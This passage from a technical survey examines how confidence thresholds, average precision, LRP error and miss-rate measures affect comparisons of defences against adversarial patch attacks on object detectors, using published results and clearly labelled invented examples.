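| With random patches and a black-background phase | 0.81 | 0.59 | 0.64 | 0.30 |
| With the mixed phase as well (full ARMOR) | 0.92 | 0.62 | 1.00 | 0.97 |

The first row is close to the halved-scores example. The attack cut mean confidence from 0.96 to 0.14 but left AP at 0.95, so most cars still ranked above most false boxes. The usual threshold of 0.5 discards a car with a score of 0.14, but with a low enough threshold the same detector would find most of the cars with few false boxes.

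How much ARMOR improves on ordinary training therefore depends heavily on the measure. Under attack, its mean confidence is 0.62, compared with 0.14 for ordinary training, which matters a great deal when the detector runs at a threshold of 0.5. Its AP is 0.97, compared with 0.95, a negligible difference on 63 images.

The version without the mixed phase shows why mean confidence isn't enough either. The black-background phase raised mean confidence under attack from 0.25 to 0.59, but AP fell from 0.92 to 0.30. Wang and colleagues found many false boxes in the predictions. They had expected this, because a detector that trains only on black backgrounds can learn to treat anything that isn't black as a car. Mean confidence is measured only on real cars, so the false boxes didn't lower it. The mixed phase removed most of the false boxes and kept the gain in confidence.

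ARMOR lowered confidence on clean images only slightly in the main test, from 0.96 to 0.92. The drop was much larger in a test with motion blur, for which Wang and colleagues filmed palm-sized toy cars. Mean confidence on clean images in that test was 0.95 with ordinary training and 0.65 with ARMOR. An operator who kept a threshold of 0.7 from the old detector would probably miss many unpatched cars after the retraining. With a patch on the roof, ARMOR had the higher mean, 0.59 compared with 0.23 for ordinary training.

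A mean of 0.62 doesn't show how many cars scored above 0.5, and the scores varied widely (the standard deviation was 0.20). Wang and colleagues also tried several variations of the attack, and the strongest lowered ARMOR's mean to 0.48.

### Masking and restoring the image

A defence that changes the image leaves the detector unchanged but gives it a different image to score. A mask may also cover part of the object, or a harmless region that the defence mistook for a patch, leaving the detector with less information. In the *DisPatch* tests, a masking defence called SAC reduced the mAP of Faster R-CNN on clean images from 96.3 to 94.2 per cent.

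Masks can add false boxes too. Another masking defence in those tests, PAD, replaced patches with black pixels, and some detectors reported the black shapes as objects. The DisPatch tests also included photographs of printed patches that make a detector report something that isn't there. An attack counted as successful if a false box overlapped the patch and scored above 0.3. For attacks that aim at no particular class, SAC raised the success rate against a detector called SSD from 31.5 to 43.7 per cent of images, but lowered it against Faster R-CNN from 58.9 to 43.1 per cent.

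Some defences run the detector on several differently masked copies of an image and pool the boxes. The same object can then have several boxes. These duplicates would lower precision, so *ObjectSeeker* (2022) prunes them.

Restoring the image gives the detector a more natural input than blacking out the patch, but the restoration can leave traces of its own. DisPatch regenerates the image in squares. When the squares were too large, it erased small objects and damaged a person's head and feet. When they were too small, it left a visible checkerboard, and the mAP of YOLOv3 on clean images fell to 87.5 per cent, compared with 93.4 per cent at the recommended size. Even at that size, Faster R-CNN reported an object at the patch in 32.7 per cent of the photographs with general attacks. Some of those boxes may come from what remained of the patch and others from the regenerated content.

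Restoration can also raise confidence above its original level. In *Enhancing Object Detection Robustness*, Kazoom, Birman and Hadar (2024) put patches on 403 photographs that each contained one main object. They recorded the detector's confidence in the right class, or zero if it chose the wrong one. The mean was 81.1 per cent on the original images and 63.2 per cent with the patch. Masking with SAC raised it to 66.0 per cent, filling the masked area from the surrounding pixels raised it to 79.5 per cent, and restoration with a diffusion model raised it to 84.8 per cent.

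Kazoom and colleagues suggest that the diffusion model often reconstructs an object's features more clearly than they appear in the original image. If it also makes parts of the background look more like objects, the detector will give false boxes higher confidence, and a threshold chosen on the original images will be too low. They did not count false boxes, so their results do not show whether this happens.

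Scoring wrong classes as zero also makes the means hard to interpret. The drop from 81.1 to 63.2 per cent could mean that every object lost about a fifth of its confidence. It could equally mean that the detector chose the wrong class in 22 per cent of the images and scored the rest as before. A lower threshold would recover the lost objects only in the first case.

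## Why the choice of threshold can reverse a comparison

Attacks and defences both change a detector's scores, so an evaluator comparing two defences has to choose a threshold for each. With a common threshold, the evaluator applies one value, often 0.5, to every defence. With a frozen threshold, the evaluator finds the value that gives each defence its highest F1 on clean validation images and keeps it for every later test. With a re-tuned threshold, the evaluator finds the value that gives the highest F1 again for each defence and test condition, so the same defence may run at 0.6 on clean images and 0.2 on attacked ones.

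### Two invented defences

The numbers in this example are invented. An evaluator tests defences A and B on images with 100 objects, first clean and then under a hiding attack. Each cell gives true positives, false positives and F1, which is 2TP / (D + 100), where D is the number of detections (TP + FP).

| Defence and images | Threshold 0.2 | Threshold 0.4 | Threshold 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, clean | 92/60, F1 0.730 | 88/22, F1 0.838 | 84/6, F1 0.884 |
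| B, clean | 90/50, F1 0.750 | 86/14, F1 0.860 | 74/6, F1 0.822 |
| A, attacked | 76/24, F1 0.760 | 58/10, F1 0.690 | 36/4, F1 0.514 |
| B, attacked | 72/40, F1 0.679 | 66/14, F1 0.733 | 50/5, F1 0.645 |

For the frozen rule, suppose the best thresholds on the clean validation images are the same as those on the clean images in the table, 0.6 for A and 0.4 for B. The rules then give these results on the attacked images.

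| Rule | Threshold for A | Threshold for B | F1 of A | F1 of B | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common, 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.760 | 0.679 | A |
| Common, 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.690 | 0.733 | B |
| Common, 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.514 | 0.645 | B |
| Frozen | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.514 | 0.733 | B |
| Re-tuned | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.760 | 0.733 | A |

A wins by 0.027 with re-tuned thresholds and loses by 0.219 with frozen ones.

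This happens because the attack lowers A's scores more than B's. On clean images, 84 of A's 92 correct boxes score at least 0.6, so 0.6 is a good threshold. Under attack, only 36 of its 76 correct boxes do. A still outputs the other 40, but the frozen threshold discards them. B has a lower threshold and loses fewer correct boxes.

A's win after re-tuning is also debatable. At its best threshold under attack, A keeps 20 more boxes than B, of which 10 are right and 10 are wrong. These extra boxes give A the higher F1 because their precision, 0.5, exceeds half of B's F1. An operator who finds a false alarm more troublesome than a miss would prefer B.

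A has the better frozen score on clean images, 0.884 against 0.860. If attacks affected fewer than about 14 per cent of images, A would have the higher F1 over all images, even with its threshold frozen at 0.6. But this advantage matters little to someone who buys a defence for its performance under attack.

### Tuning to an attack that nobody has announced

To re-tune A's threshold to 0.2, the evaluator needs annotated images of an attack that the operator usually doesn't know about.

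In *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?*, Dang, Delmas and colleagues (2024) studied this problem for monitors, programs that flag an image classifier's predictions when they are likely to be wrong. Like a detector, a monitor gives each prediction a score and needs a threshold. They tested 24 monitors against nine threats, three of them adversarial attacks. They chose each threshold in four ways: using ordinary images alone, or ordinary images plus examples of the threat under test, of the other eight threats, or of all nine.

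They always measured performance on images that they had not used to choose the threshold. Their design therefore separates the advantage of knowing what the attack looks like from that of having seen the test images, whereas re-tuning combines the two.

Dang and colleagues also argue that engineers who knew which threats a system would meet would normally add examples of them to the training data. This applies directly to defences, because an operator with enough annotated attacked images to re-tune a threshold could also use them to retrain the detector, and the evaluator would then have a different defence to test.

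Choosing the threshold on separate data removes only the second advantage. *From Patterns to Threats* (2026), which describes an anomaly detector for industrial and other computer-controlled physical systems, chooses the threshold with the highest F1 on validation data, without using the test data. But computing F1 requires labelled anomalies, so the developers still used examples of anomalies to choose the threshold. Under the frozen rule for defences, the validation images are clean, so the threshold does not depend on the attack.

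Re-tuning the threshold for each condition also combines results that no single threshold can achieve. With re-tuning, A's F1 is 0.884 on clean images (at a threshold of 0.6) and 0.760 on attacked ones (at 0.2). With a single threshold for both conditions, A's best average F1 is 0.764 and B's is 0.797, both at 0.4.

The cost of running A at 0.2 all the time would show up on clean images. There it draws 60 false boxes, compared with 6 at its frozen threshold, and its precision falls from 0.93 to 0.61. B draws 14 false boxes on clean images at the threshold that gives its re-tuned score. The re-tuned comparison therefore sets a defence with 60 false alarms in ordinary use against one with 14, and the attacked F1 scores do not reveal the difference. If the evaluator instead puts both at 0.6, where each draws 6 false boxes on clean images, B finds 50 attacked objects and A finds 36. (Comparing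 defences at a fixed number of false alarms is a method in its own right.)

An operator could reach A's 0.760 by adding an alarm that recognises the attack and lowers the threshold to 0.2 while it lasts. The alarm would then be part of the defence, so the evaluator would have to include the attacks it misses and the clean images on which it wrongly lowers the threshold.

### The bias of a maximum

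Even if the operator knew the attack, a re-tuned F1 would tend to be too high. Every F1 on a finite test set depends partly on chance, and an evaluator who reports the highest of several values tends to pick one that chance has raised. Lipton and colleagues describe an extreme case, the winner's curse, in which a single lucky example can determine the threshold.

In the invented example, an F1 near 0.73 on 100 objects has a standard error of about 0.035 if the detector finds or misses each object independently. Suppose two thresholds have the same true F1 and the evaluator reports the better result. If the errors at the two thresholds were independent, the reported F1 would be too high by about 0.020 on average. In practice most boxes pass both thresholds, so the errors are correlated. With a correlation of 0.8, the average excess is about 0.009.

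This bias cancels out when it is equally large for both defences, but its size can differ because a defence with a flat F1 curve has many thresholds that could score highest by luck, while one with a sharp peak has few. A's lead of 0.027 is also smaller than the standard error of either score, so it would be weak evidence even without the bias. B's lead of 0.219 with frozen thresholds is far too large for either the bias or sampling error to explain.

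Some evaluators also set thresholds on test data in anomaly detection, the task of picking out unusual items such as faults or intrusions. In the procedure that Fourure, Javaid and colleagues (2021) call theoretically unbiased in *Anomaly Detection*, the evaluator sets the threshold on the training data and measures F1 on separate test data. But they explain that anomalies are scarce, so some researchers move all of them into the test set to get a more precise result, and then have to set the threshold there too.

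Some evaluators set the threshold so that the detector flags as many items as there are anomalies in the test set. This makes precision, recall and F1 equal, so Fourure and colleagues treat equal values in published results as a sign that the evaluator used the true share of anomalies. Setting the threshold this way uses only the number of anomalies from the test labels. Maximising F1 relies on the labels more heavily, because the evaluator checks every threshold against them.

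Averaging over many tests does not correct for re-tuning the threshold in each one. *BayPrAnoMeta* (2026), a paper on detecting defects in industrial images from a few examples, finds the best threshold separately for each of 300 randomly drawn test episodes and averages the resulting F1 scores. More episodes make the average more precise, but it remains too high because each score is the maximum over the thresholds tried.

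Evaluators can easily avoid choosing the threshold on the same images they use to measure F1. *FedAD-Bench* (2024), a benchmark for anomaly detection, proposes splitting the test set into two parts with the same share of anomalies, then choosing the threshold on one part and measuring F1 on the other. Evaluators of a defence could split the attacked images in the same way. This would remove the bias from taking the maximum F1, but the threshold would still depend on annotated examples of the attack.

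Another option is to report the maximum F1 and label it as a maximum. For its main results, *ContraLog* (2026), a paper on anomalies in computer logs, sets the threshold on every dataset at the 95th percentile of the scores of normal training data. An appendix gives the best F1 that someone could reach by using the test labels to choose the threshold, such as 83.94 per cent on the HDFS dataset, and describes it as theoretical.

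Maximising F1 can also produce a useless threshold. In 116 of the 864 experiments by Dang and colleagues, the threshold with the highest F1 on the tuning images made the monitor reject every test sample. They attributed this to the imbalance between right and wrong predictions in the tuning images, and tried rebalancing the data and replacing F1 with another measure.

### Weights that change with the number of boxes

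Hand and Christen (2018), in *A note on using the F-measure for evaluating data linkage algorithms*, object to F1 comparisons on different grounds. Their field is record linkage, which looks for database records that refer to the same person or publication. They show that F1, although it is a harmonic mean, also equals an ordinary weighted average of precision and recall:

F1 = [D / (D + G)] × precision + [G / (D + G)] × recall

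The weight on precision is D / (D + G), so it grows with the number of boxes the detector keeps. In the re-tuned comparison, A keeps 100 boxes and B keeps 80, so precision has a weight of 0.50 for A and 0.44 for B. Hand and Christen argue that the task, not the method under test, should determine how much precision matters relative to recall. They liken comparing methods under different weights to concluding that one person is taller than another because the first person's height in centimetres is a larger number than the second's in inches.

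Their objection also applies to frozen thresholds, and more strongly, because the weights differ most where the attack has removed the most boxes. At a threshold of 0.6, A keeps only 40 boxes on the attacked images, so precision has a weight of 0.29 in its F1, against 0.44 for B.

An evaluator can check whether this matters by scoring both defences with the same weighted average of precision and recall. With frozen thresholds, A has a precision of 0.90 and a recall of 0.36, while B has 0.825 and 0.66. B scores higher unless precision gets more than 80 per cent of the weight. With re-tuned thresholds, A has 0.76 for both and B's figures are unchanged, so A scores higher only if precision gets less than about 61 per cent. B's lead with frozen thresholds therefore holds over a wider range of views on how much false alarms matter than A's lead with re-tuned thresholds.

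Whether F1 has changing weights, as Hand and Christen argue, depends on which way of writing it is treated as basic. In their formula, an ordinary average, the weights change in exactly the way needed to keep the two terms equal, because each term simplifies to TP / (D + G). In the harmonic mean, the weights are fixed at one half each, but they apply to 1/precision and 1/recall. The only reason Hand and Christen give for treating the ordinary average as basic is that its weights are easier to interpret.

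Classifiers with equal F1 scores can behave very differently. In *A Review of the F-Measure*, Christen, Hand and Kirielle (2023) construct two classifiers that both have an F1 of 0.769 on the same 1,000 objects. One has a precision of 0.942 and a recall of 0.650, and the other has a precision of 0.654 and a recall of 0.933. Christen et al. recommend never reporting F1 without precision and recall.

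Hand and Christen's remedy is to choose thresholds so that every method makes the same number of predictions. As a convention, they suggest setting that number to the number of true matches. For a detector, this means keeping G boxes, where G is the number of ground-truth objects. Precision and recall then have equal weight, and precision, recall and F1 are all equal.

The remedy does not settle the invented comparison, because the result depends on which images the evaluator uses to match the number of boxes kept. If the evaluator matches them at 100 on the attacked images, A's threshold is 0.2 and its F1 is 0.760. B's threshold is between 0.2 and 0.4, where it has between 66 and 72 correct boxes, so its F1 is at most 0.72 and A scores higher. If the evaluator matches them at 100 on the clean images instead, B's threshold is 0.4 and A's is between 0.4 and 0.6. At those thresholds, A has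 at most 58 correct boxes and at least 4 false ones on the attacked images, so its F1 is at most 0.716, below B's 0.733.

Keeping a fixed number of boxes requires no annotations. An operator who always kept the 100 highest-scoring boxes would get A's F1 of 0.760 under attack without knowing about the attack. But this works only for a complete set of images with a known number of objects. Christen and colleagues point out that nobody can rank cases that have not arrived yet, so a system that handles cases one at a time needs an absolute threshold. A surveillance camera handles images as they arrive, and the number of people in view changes throughout the day.

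### The case for re-tuning

Some researchers recommend re-tuning the threshold because they think it is fairer. *A Revealing Large-Scale Evaluation of Unsupervised Anomaly Detection Algorithms* (2022) advises using the threshold that gives each model its highest F1, so that a badly chosen threshold doesn't put any model at a disadvantage.

A common threshold can lower a defence's F1 merely because of the scale of its scores. Hand and Christen illustrate the problem with the task of finding duplicates among 1,295 records of machine-learning publications. They compared four scoring methods, which gave different weights to author, title, venue and year. When they plotted F1 against the threshold, two of the curves crossed at a threshold of about 0.7. They call such a crossing meaningless, because a score of 0.7 from one method is unrelated to a score of 0.7 from another.

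By this argument, A's lead at 0.2 and B's at 0.4 mean little unless the defence has to go into a system with a fixed threshold. But a change of scale can't remove every reversal. Hand and Christen plotted the same four methods against the weight on recall, which in their view makes the methods comparable. One method was best up to a weight of about 0.55, a second was best over a short range above that, and a third was best beyond that range, while the fourth was never best.

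Defences may scale their confidence scores differently, which is a good reason to reject a common threshold but not a good reason to tune thresholds on attacked images. Suppose a defence C returns B's boxes with every score halved, on both clean and attacked images. At a common threshold of 0.2, C has an F1 of 0.733 under attack and B has 0.679, although they detect objects equally well. With frozen thresholds, C runs at 0.2 and B at 0.4, and both have an F1 of 0.733. A frozen threshold corrects for any scale that a defence has on clean images. It doesn't correct for a change of scale that the attack causes, and it shouldn't, because nobody will make that correction when the detector is in use.

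A better argument for re-tuning is that the re-tuned F1 is an upper bound on the defence's F1 at any threshold. If this best F1 is poor under attack, changing the threshold will not make the defence perform well. If it is good but the F1 at the frozen threshold is poor, the defence still finds the objects and only the threshold is wrong.

In the invented example, the upper bound makes it possible to split each defence's loss into two parts.

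| Defence | Best F1, clean | Best F1, attacked | Frozen F1, attacked | Loss at any threshold | Further loss from the frozen threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.884 | 0.760 | 0.514 | 0.124 | 0.246 |
| B | 0.860 | 0.733 | 0.733 | 0.127 | 0.000 |

Even with the best threshold in the table for each defence, the attack lowers the F1 of A and B by almost the same amount. They differ because the attack shifts only A's best threshold. A's developers should therefore work on stabilising its confidence under attack, since it already finds objects as well as B. Frozen scores alone would not show this, and re-tuned scores alone would make A look like the better defence.

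### The question behind each rule

The same kind of reversal occurs outside object detection. Hernández-Orallo, Flach and Ferri (2012), in *A Unified View of Performance Metrics*, study threshold choice methods, their term for rules that turn a model's scores into decisions. They start with a naive Bayes model and a decision tree tested on the same data.

They measure each by its expected loss, the average cost of its errors when every relative cost of a miss and a false alarm on their scale is equally likely. The scale runs from 0, when only false alarms matter, to 1, when only misses do. A lower loss is better.

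| How the user sets the threshold | Loss of naive Bayes | Loss of decision tree | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| At 0.5, whatever the costs | 0.510 | 0.375 | Decision tree |
| At the relative cost of a miss, trusting the scores as probabilities | 0.328 | 0.231 | Decision tree |
| So that the share of positive decisions equals that relative cost | 0.188 | 0.248 | Naive Bayes |
| At the best possible value for each cost | 0.095 | 0.209 | Naive Bayes |

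Naive Bayes ranks the examples better, but its scores are less accurate as probabilities. It therefore does worse when the threshold rule treats the scores as probabilities, and better when the rule uses only their order. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues conclude that a model has an expected loss only in combination with a rule for choosing the threshold, so a comparison of models needs to specify that rule.

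The last row corresponds to re-tuning. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues describe it as an optimistic limit, which assumes that the user knows the costs and class proportions at the time of use and can use them to find the best threshold for unlabelled data. They doubt the second assumption even without an attacker, because a threshold that is optimal on a large validation set may not be optimal on the test set.

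A common threshold corresponds to the first row. They consider a fixed threshold reasonable if the evaluator knows the conditions of use and sets the threshold to suit them. The frozen rule follows that advice for clean images, the only conditions an operator can prepare for without knowing the attack.

Their theory doesn't prove that one rule is right for defences. Their loss is not F1, and the conditions that vary in their analysis are the costs and the proportions of the classes, whereas an attack changes the scores themselves. But their main point carries over, because each rule for comparing defences answers a different question:

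- A common threshold shows which defence would do better in an existing system whose threshold will stay as it is.
- A frozen threshold shows which defence would do better if the operator set it up on clean images and the attack came without warning.
- A re-tuned threshold shows which defence would do better if someone could find the right threshold for this particular attack.

The frozen comparison is the relevant one for most claims about robustness, because they concern a system in use. By that comparison, B is the better defence under attack in the invented example.

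### Re-tuning by default

An evaluator can re-tune thresholds unintentionally, because some widely used software does it automatically. Ultralytics, which develops several versions of the YOLO detector, supplies a validation command that prints a table of precision and recall. According to Ultralytics' *YOLO Performance Metrics*, both are measured at a single confidence threshold. To choose it, the software computes F1 at every threshold for each class on the images being evaluated, averages the curves over the classes, smooths the result and picks the threshold at its peak.

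Suppose an evaluator runs the command for A and B on clean and attacked images, then calculates F1 from the printed precision and recall. If there is only one class and smoothing makes no difference, A scores 0.884 on clean images and 0.760 on attacked ones, while B scores 0.860 and 0.733. A appears to be better on both. The threshold behind A's results moved from 0.6 to 0.2, but the printed table has no column for it.

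Smoothing makes the choice of threshold less sensitive to a single box, which should reduce the bias of the maximum but doesn't remove it. The operator also still doesn't know the attack. With several classes, the software uses one threshold for all of them, so an individual class may not reach its best F1.

The command's conf setting only discards boxes below the given value before the software finds the peak F1, so it does not fix the threshold used for the reported score. Its default in validation is 0.001, which keeps nearly every box. If the evaluator wanted a common threshold of 0.2 and passed that value for B on the attacked images, the software would still report the F1 of 0.733 at 0.4 instead of 0.679 at 0.2.

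Ultralytics gives figures for its small YOLO26n model on COCO, where F1 peaks at a confidence threshold of about 0.20. With the default setting, the table shows a precision of 0.66, while the confusion matrix from the same run, which counts every box scoring above 0.001, gives 0.039. The table and the matrix also match boxes and combine classes differently, but most of the gap comes from the thousands of low-scoring boxes that the table's threshold excludes.

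Ultralytics warns about this problem in its own training material. *Reading Detection Metrics Honestly* tells students not to quote the two columns as the model's precision and recall, because the model normally makes predictions at a threshold of 0.25. In the lesson's example, the table shows a recall of 0.80 and a precision of 0.55 for people, but at 0.25 the recall is 0.54 and the precision is 1.00. The example has only four images with ten people, so the size of the difference means little, but it shows how far the table can be from what a user would see.

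In the comments below the guide, an Ultralytics developer suggests calculating a single F1 for all classes either from the average precision and average recall or by averaging the F1 scores of the classes. On the lesson's four images, the first method gives 0.701 and the second 0.684. Two evaluators could therefore report F1 scores for the same run that differ by more than half of A's re-tuned lead over B.

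The software does make a frozen comparison possible, because it stores precision and recall for each class at every confidence threshold as well as printing the table. An evaluator can run the command on clean validation images, note the threshold where F1 peaks, and then read precision and recall under attack at that threshold from the stored curves.

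## Measures that cover many thresholds

An evaluator can avoid choosing a threshold by using a measure that combines results from many thresholds. Average precision (AP) is the usual choice in object detection, and pedestrian detection has its own measure, the log-average miss rate. Both depend on how the confidence scores rank the boxes, not on the scores' values.

### From the precision-recall curve to AP

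The precision-recall curve plots the precision and recall at every threshold, with recall on the horizontal axis. In the eight-box pedestrian list, the curve starts at a recall of 0.2 and a precision of 1. As the threshold falls, each correct box moves the curve to the right, and each false box moves it straight down. The curve ends at a recall of 0.8 and a precision of 0.5.

AP is the area under this curve. Oksuz, Cam and colleagues (2020), in *A Ranking-based, Balanced Loss Function Unifying Classification and Localisation in Object Detection*, write it as an average, which is easier to compute by hand. Go down the list and note the precision each time a correct box appears. The four correct boxes come first, second, fourth and sixth, so the precisions are 1/1, 2/2, 3/4 and 4/6. The fifth pedestrian has no box at any threshold and counts as 0. Then

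AP = (1 + 1 + 0.75 + 0.667 + 0) / 5 = 0.683

Most software first smooths the curve by replacing the precision at each recall with the highest precision at that recall or any higher recall. *Designing Object Detection Models for TinyML* (2025) calls this the interpolated precision. It is meant to remove small wiggles caused by minor changes in the ranking. Smoothing changes nothing in the eight-box list, because the precisions at the correct boxes never rise. If the false box at 0.80 scored 0.99 instead, those precisions would be 0.5, 0.667, 0.75 and 0.667, and AP would be 0.517. Interpolation would raise the first two to 0.75 and AP to 0.583, so a false box at the top of the list lowers AP less with smoothing than without it.

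Some programs also approximate the area by averaging the interpolated precision at evenly spaced recall values. The Pascal challenge used 11 points in 2007, and COCO uses 101. For the eight-box list, 11 points give 0.712 and 101 points give 0.686.

These details can change AP as much as a defence does. In *One Metric to Measure them All*, interpolation added less than 0.1 percentage points to the AP of six detectors on people, the most common class in COCO. On toasters, the rarest, it added 2.2 points on average and 6.2 for one detector. In the same paper, a Faster R-CNN tested on Pascal images had an AP of 79.5 per cent with one standard program and 82.3 with another. According to the paper, the gap is mainly due to how the programs compute the area. Two defences are therefore hard to compare if their developers scored them with different software.

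### Stricter overlap

AP also depends on the IoU minimum. AP at a minimum of 0.5 is often written AP50. Like F1, it does not measure how tightly a correct box fits. COCO's main score averages AP over ten minimums, from 0.50 to 0.95 in steps of 0.05, so a box with an IoU of 0.72 counts as correct at the first five minimums and as false at the other five.

Averaging AP over several IoU thresholds rewards detectors whose most confident boxes are also the tightest. Oksuz and colleagues construct an example with ten candidate boxes, four of which are on objects, with IoUs of 0.95, 0.80, 0.65 and 0.50. AP50 is 0.51 regardless of which of the four boxes has which IoU. Averaged over four IoU thresholds, AP is 0.37 if the more confident boxes are tighter and 0.20 if the order is reversed.

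### What AP leaves out

AP has an advantage in comparing defences because a defence cannot do better merely by having confidence scores that suit a particular threshold. *RipBench* (2026), a benchmark for finding rip currents in images of the sea, reports AP without choosing a threshold, but has to choose one for each model on validation images before calculating F1.

The drawback is that AP does not change when confidence scores fall but keep the same order, which is partly why Yang and colleagues rejected it for face detectors. In the halved-scores example, AP stays at 0.683.

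AP also ignores every false box that scores below the last correct one. In the eight-box list, the false boxes at 0.30 and 0.20 do not lower AP, and a thousand more at 0.10 would not lower it either. *Multi-Granularity 3D Kidney Lesion Characterization from CT Volumes* (2026) confirms this in a simulation. False predictions ranked below all the correct ones left AP unchanged, while those mixed evenly among the correct ones lowered it steadily.

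False boxes that score below the last correct box do not affect AP. After a hiding attack, the last correct box may have a high score, so false boxes below it may still pass a sensible threshold. Suppose a detector finds only one of five pedestrians, with a score of 0.95, and a defence then causes five false boxes with scores around 0.90. AP is 0.2 with or without the false boxes, but at a threshold of 0.5 they reduce precision from 1 to 0.17.

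Detectors with the same AP can also suit different purposes. Oksuz and colleagues describe one that finds half the objects and draws no false boxes, and another that finds all of them but draws a near-duplicate of each correct box. Their precision-recall curves cross, and both have an AP of 0.5. The second would be better for an emergency braking system, since its extra boxes at least sit on real pedestrians. The first may be better for tracking objects through a video, because each false box could start a false track. F1 doesn't distinguish the two detectors either, since it is 0.67 for both.

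Much of an AP score can come from boxes with confidence below any threshold an operator would use. Oksuz and colleagues compared a RetinaNet and a Faster R-CNN that both had a mean AP of 39.8 per cent on COCO. RetinaNet produced 486,108 boxes for 36,781 objects, and 87 per cent of those boxes had confidence below 0.25. Faster R-CNN produced 127,039 boxes. RetinaNet had the higher AP on zebras, 89.9 per cent against 88.0, but its lead came from the low-precision end of the precision-recall curve, where many low-confidence boxes found a few more animals.

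For the same reason, AP can still depend on a confidence threshold. If the software discards boxes below 0.5 before computing AP, the eight-box list loses its fourth correct box and AP falls to 0.55. An evaluator who applies this cut-off to only one of two defences will get a difference in AP unrelated to robustness.

AP is also very noisy when there are few objects. In the kidney simulation, its standard error exceeded 0.10 for classes with five or fewer examples, and a single change in the ranking could move AP by more than 0.2.

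### AP and the detector in use

*A Comparative Study of Modern Object Detectors for Robust Apple Detection* (2026) includes two detectors that AP and F1 rank differently. YOLO11n had the highest AP averaged over the strict IoU levels. But at a common threshold of 0.05, it drew 920 false boxes and missed 46 apples, for an F1 of 0.752, while YOLOv10n drew 745 false boxes and missed 66 apples, for an F1 of 0.781. A threshold of 0.05 is very low, so the order might change at a higher one. AP alone doesn't show how many false boxes either detector would draw in an orchard.

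*Conformal Object Detection by Sequential Risk Control* (2025) treats the threshold as a separate problem, noting that mean AP covers a range of thresholds but the user of a detector has to fix one. It sets the threshold on annotated images to obtain a statistical guarantee, for example on how often the detector keeps fewer boxes than there are objects. Such guarantees depend on later images resembling the ones used to set the threshold, but an attacker makes them differ.

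Two earlier studies judged detectors at the thresholds the detectors would run with. Both chose a threshold for each class on ordinary validation images and kept it for images from other conditions. Taylor and colleagues similarly note that thresholds chosen this way do not guarantee any particular miss rate once conditions change. In one of the studies, a Faster R-CNN trained on one collection of road scenes and tested on another failed mainly by missing objects. Measuring a detector at those thresholds would at least reveal the misses.

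### Localisation Recall Precision error

Oksuz and colleagues proposed Localisation Recall Precision (LRP) error as an alternative to AP. It applies to one threshold at a time and combines false boxes, missed objects and loose boxes:

LRP = [sum over correct boxes of (1 − IoU) / (1 − τ) + FP + FN] / (TP + FP + FN)

Here τ is the minimum IoU, usually 0.5. Each false box or missed object adds 1 to the total. A correct box adds 0 if it fits perfectly, 0.4 if its IoU is 0.8 and τ is 0.5, and almost 1 if its IoU is barely above τ. Dividing the total by the number of terms gives an average error between 0 and 1, where lower is better.

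Optimal LRP is the lowest LRP across all thresholds. If the correct boxes in the eight-box list fit perfectly, the LRP values at the thresholds where the last box kept is correct are as follows.

| Threshold | TP | FP | FN | LRP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 1 | 0 | 4 | 4/5 = 0.800 |
| 0.90 | 2 | 0 | 3 | 3/5 = 0.600 |
| 0.70 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 3/6 = 0.500 |
| 0.40 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 3/7 = 0.429 |

Optimal LRP is 3/7, at the threshold of 0.40 that also maximises F1. The two measures always have the same best threshold when every correct box fits perfectly, because LRP then equals (2 − 2F1) / (2 − F1), which falls as F1 rises.

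F1 and LRP can be best at different thresholds when some boxes fit loosely. Suppose the box with confidence 0.40 has an IoU of only 0.55, while the other correct boxes still fit perfectly. The loose box now adds 0.9 to the total error, and LRP at a threshold of 0.40 rises to 3.9/7, or 0.557. The lowest LRP is then 0.500, at a threshold of 0.70. F1 is still highest at 0.40 because it counts the loose box as fully correct.

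LRP also splits into three parts: the average looseness of the correct boxes, 1 − precision and 1 − recall. These parts distinguish the two detectors with an AP of 0.5, which also share an LRP of 0.5, because one detector's error comes entirely from missed objects and the other's entirely from false boxes. An evaluator who considers misses worse than false boxes can use a weighted version of LRP. *One Metric to Measure them All* gives the example of a ballistic missile detector, where false alarms are acceptable but misses are not.

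### Thresholds for each class

Oksuz and colleagues used optimal LRP to find the best threshold for each class of COCO. These thresholds ranged from 0.18 to 0.93 for one Faster R-CNN, from 0.28 to 0.70 for a RetinaNet and from 0.08 to 0.63 for a version of SSD. A later paper found that performance can change abruptly near the best threshold. The detector ATSS, despite an AP of 39.4 per cent on COCO, had no correct boxes above a threshold of 0.75 in the classes plotted.

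Oksuz and colleagues' video detector finds objects in each frame and links the boxes between frames. On 346 videos, replacing a single confidence threshold of 0.5 for all classes with a separate threshold for each class raised mean AP from 54.4 to 56.1 per cent. Mean optimal LRP improved only from 0.656 to 0.651. Most of the benefit went to classes whose best threshold was far from 0.5. AP for buses, whose threshold was 0.27, rose from 39.8 to 48.5 per cent.

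The same experiment shows that AP and LRP can rank detectors differently when some discard boxes. The original detector, which processed each frame separately and discarded nothing, had a higher mean AP (61.9 per cent) than either video version but a worse optimal LRP (0.669). Discarding weak boxes lowered the video versions' AP but did not worsen their optimal LRP.

For comparing defences, though, optimal LRP has the same weakness as re-tuned F1, because it evaluates each detector at its own best threshold in every test condition. If every score in the eight-box list halves, optimal LRP is still 3/7, now at a threshold of 0.20. LRP at a fixed threshold avoids this problem. At 0.40, the same halving raises it from 0.429 to 0.667.

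### Misses at a given rate of false alarms

Pedestrian detection has a different tradition of evaluation, which began with research on cars. In the standard reference, *Pedestrian Detection* (2011), Dollár and colleagues evaluated sixteen detectors on six collections of images. They plotted the miss rate (1 − recall) against the number of false positives per image (FPPI) as the threshold varied. For driving, they preferred this to precision and recall because there is a limit to the acceptable number of false boxes per image, however many pedestrians are present.

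Precision depends on how many pedestrians there are. Adding the two pedestrian-free images from the earlier example to the eight-box list lowers AP from 0.683 to 0.580, but the miss rate and FPPI stay the same at every threshold.

The simplest way to use the curve is to read the miss rate at one point. *Deep convolutional neural networks for pedestrian detection* (2015) uses 0.1 FPPI, which it describes as a reasonable working condition for a real system. At 25 frames per second, that is still 2.5 false boxes per second.

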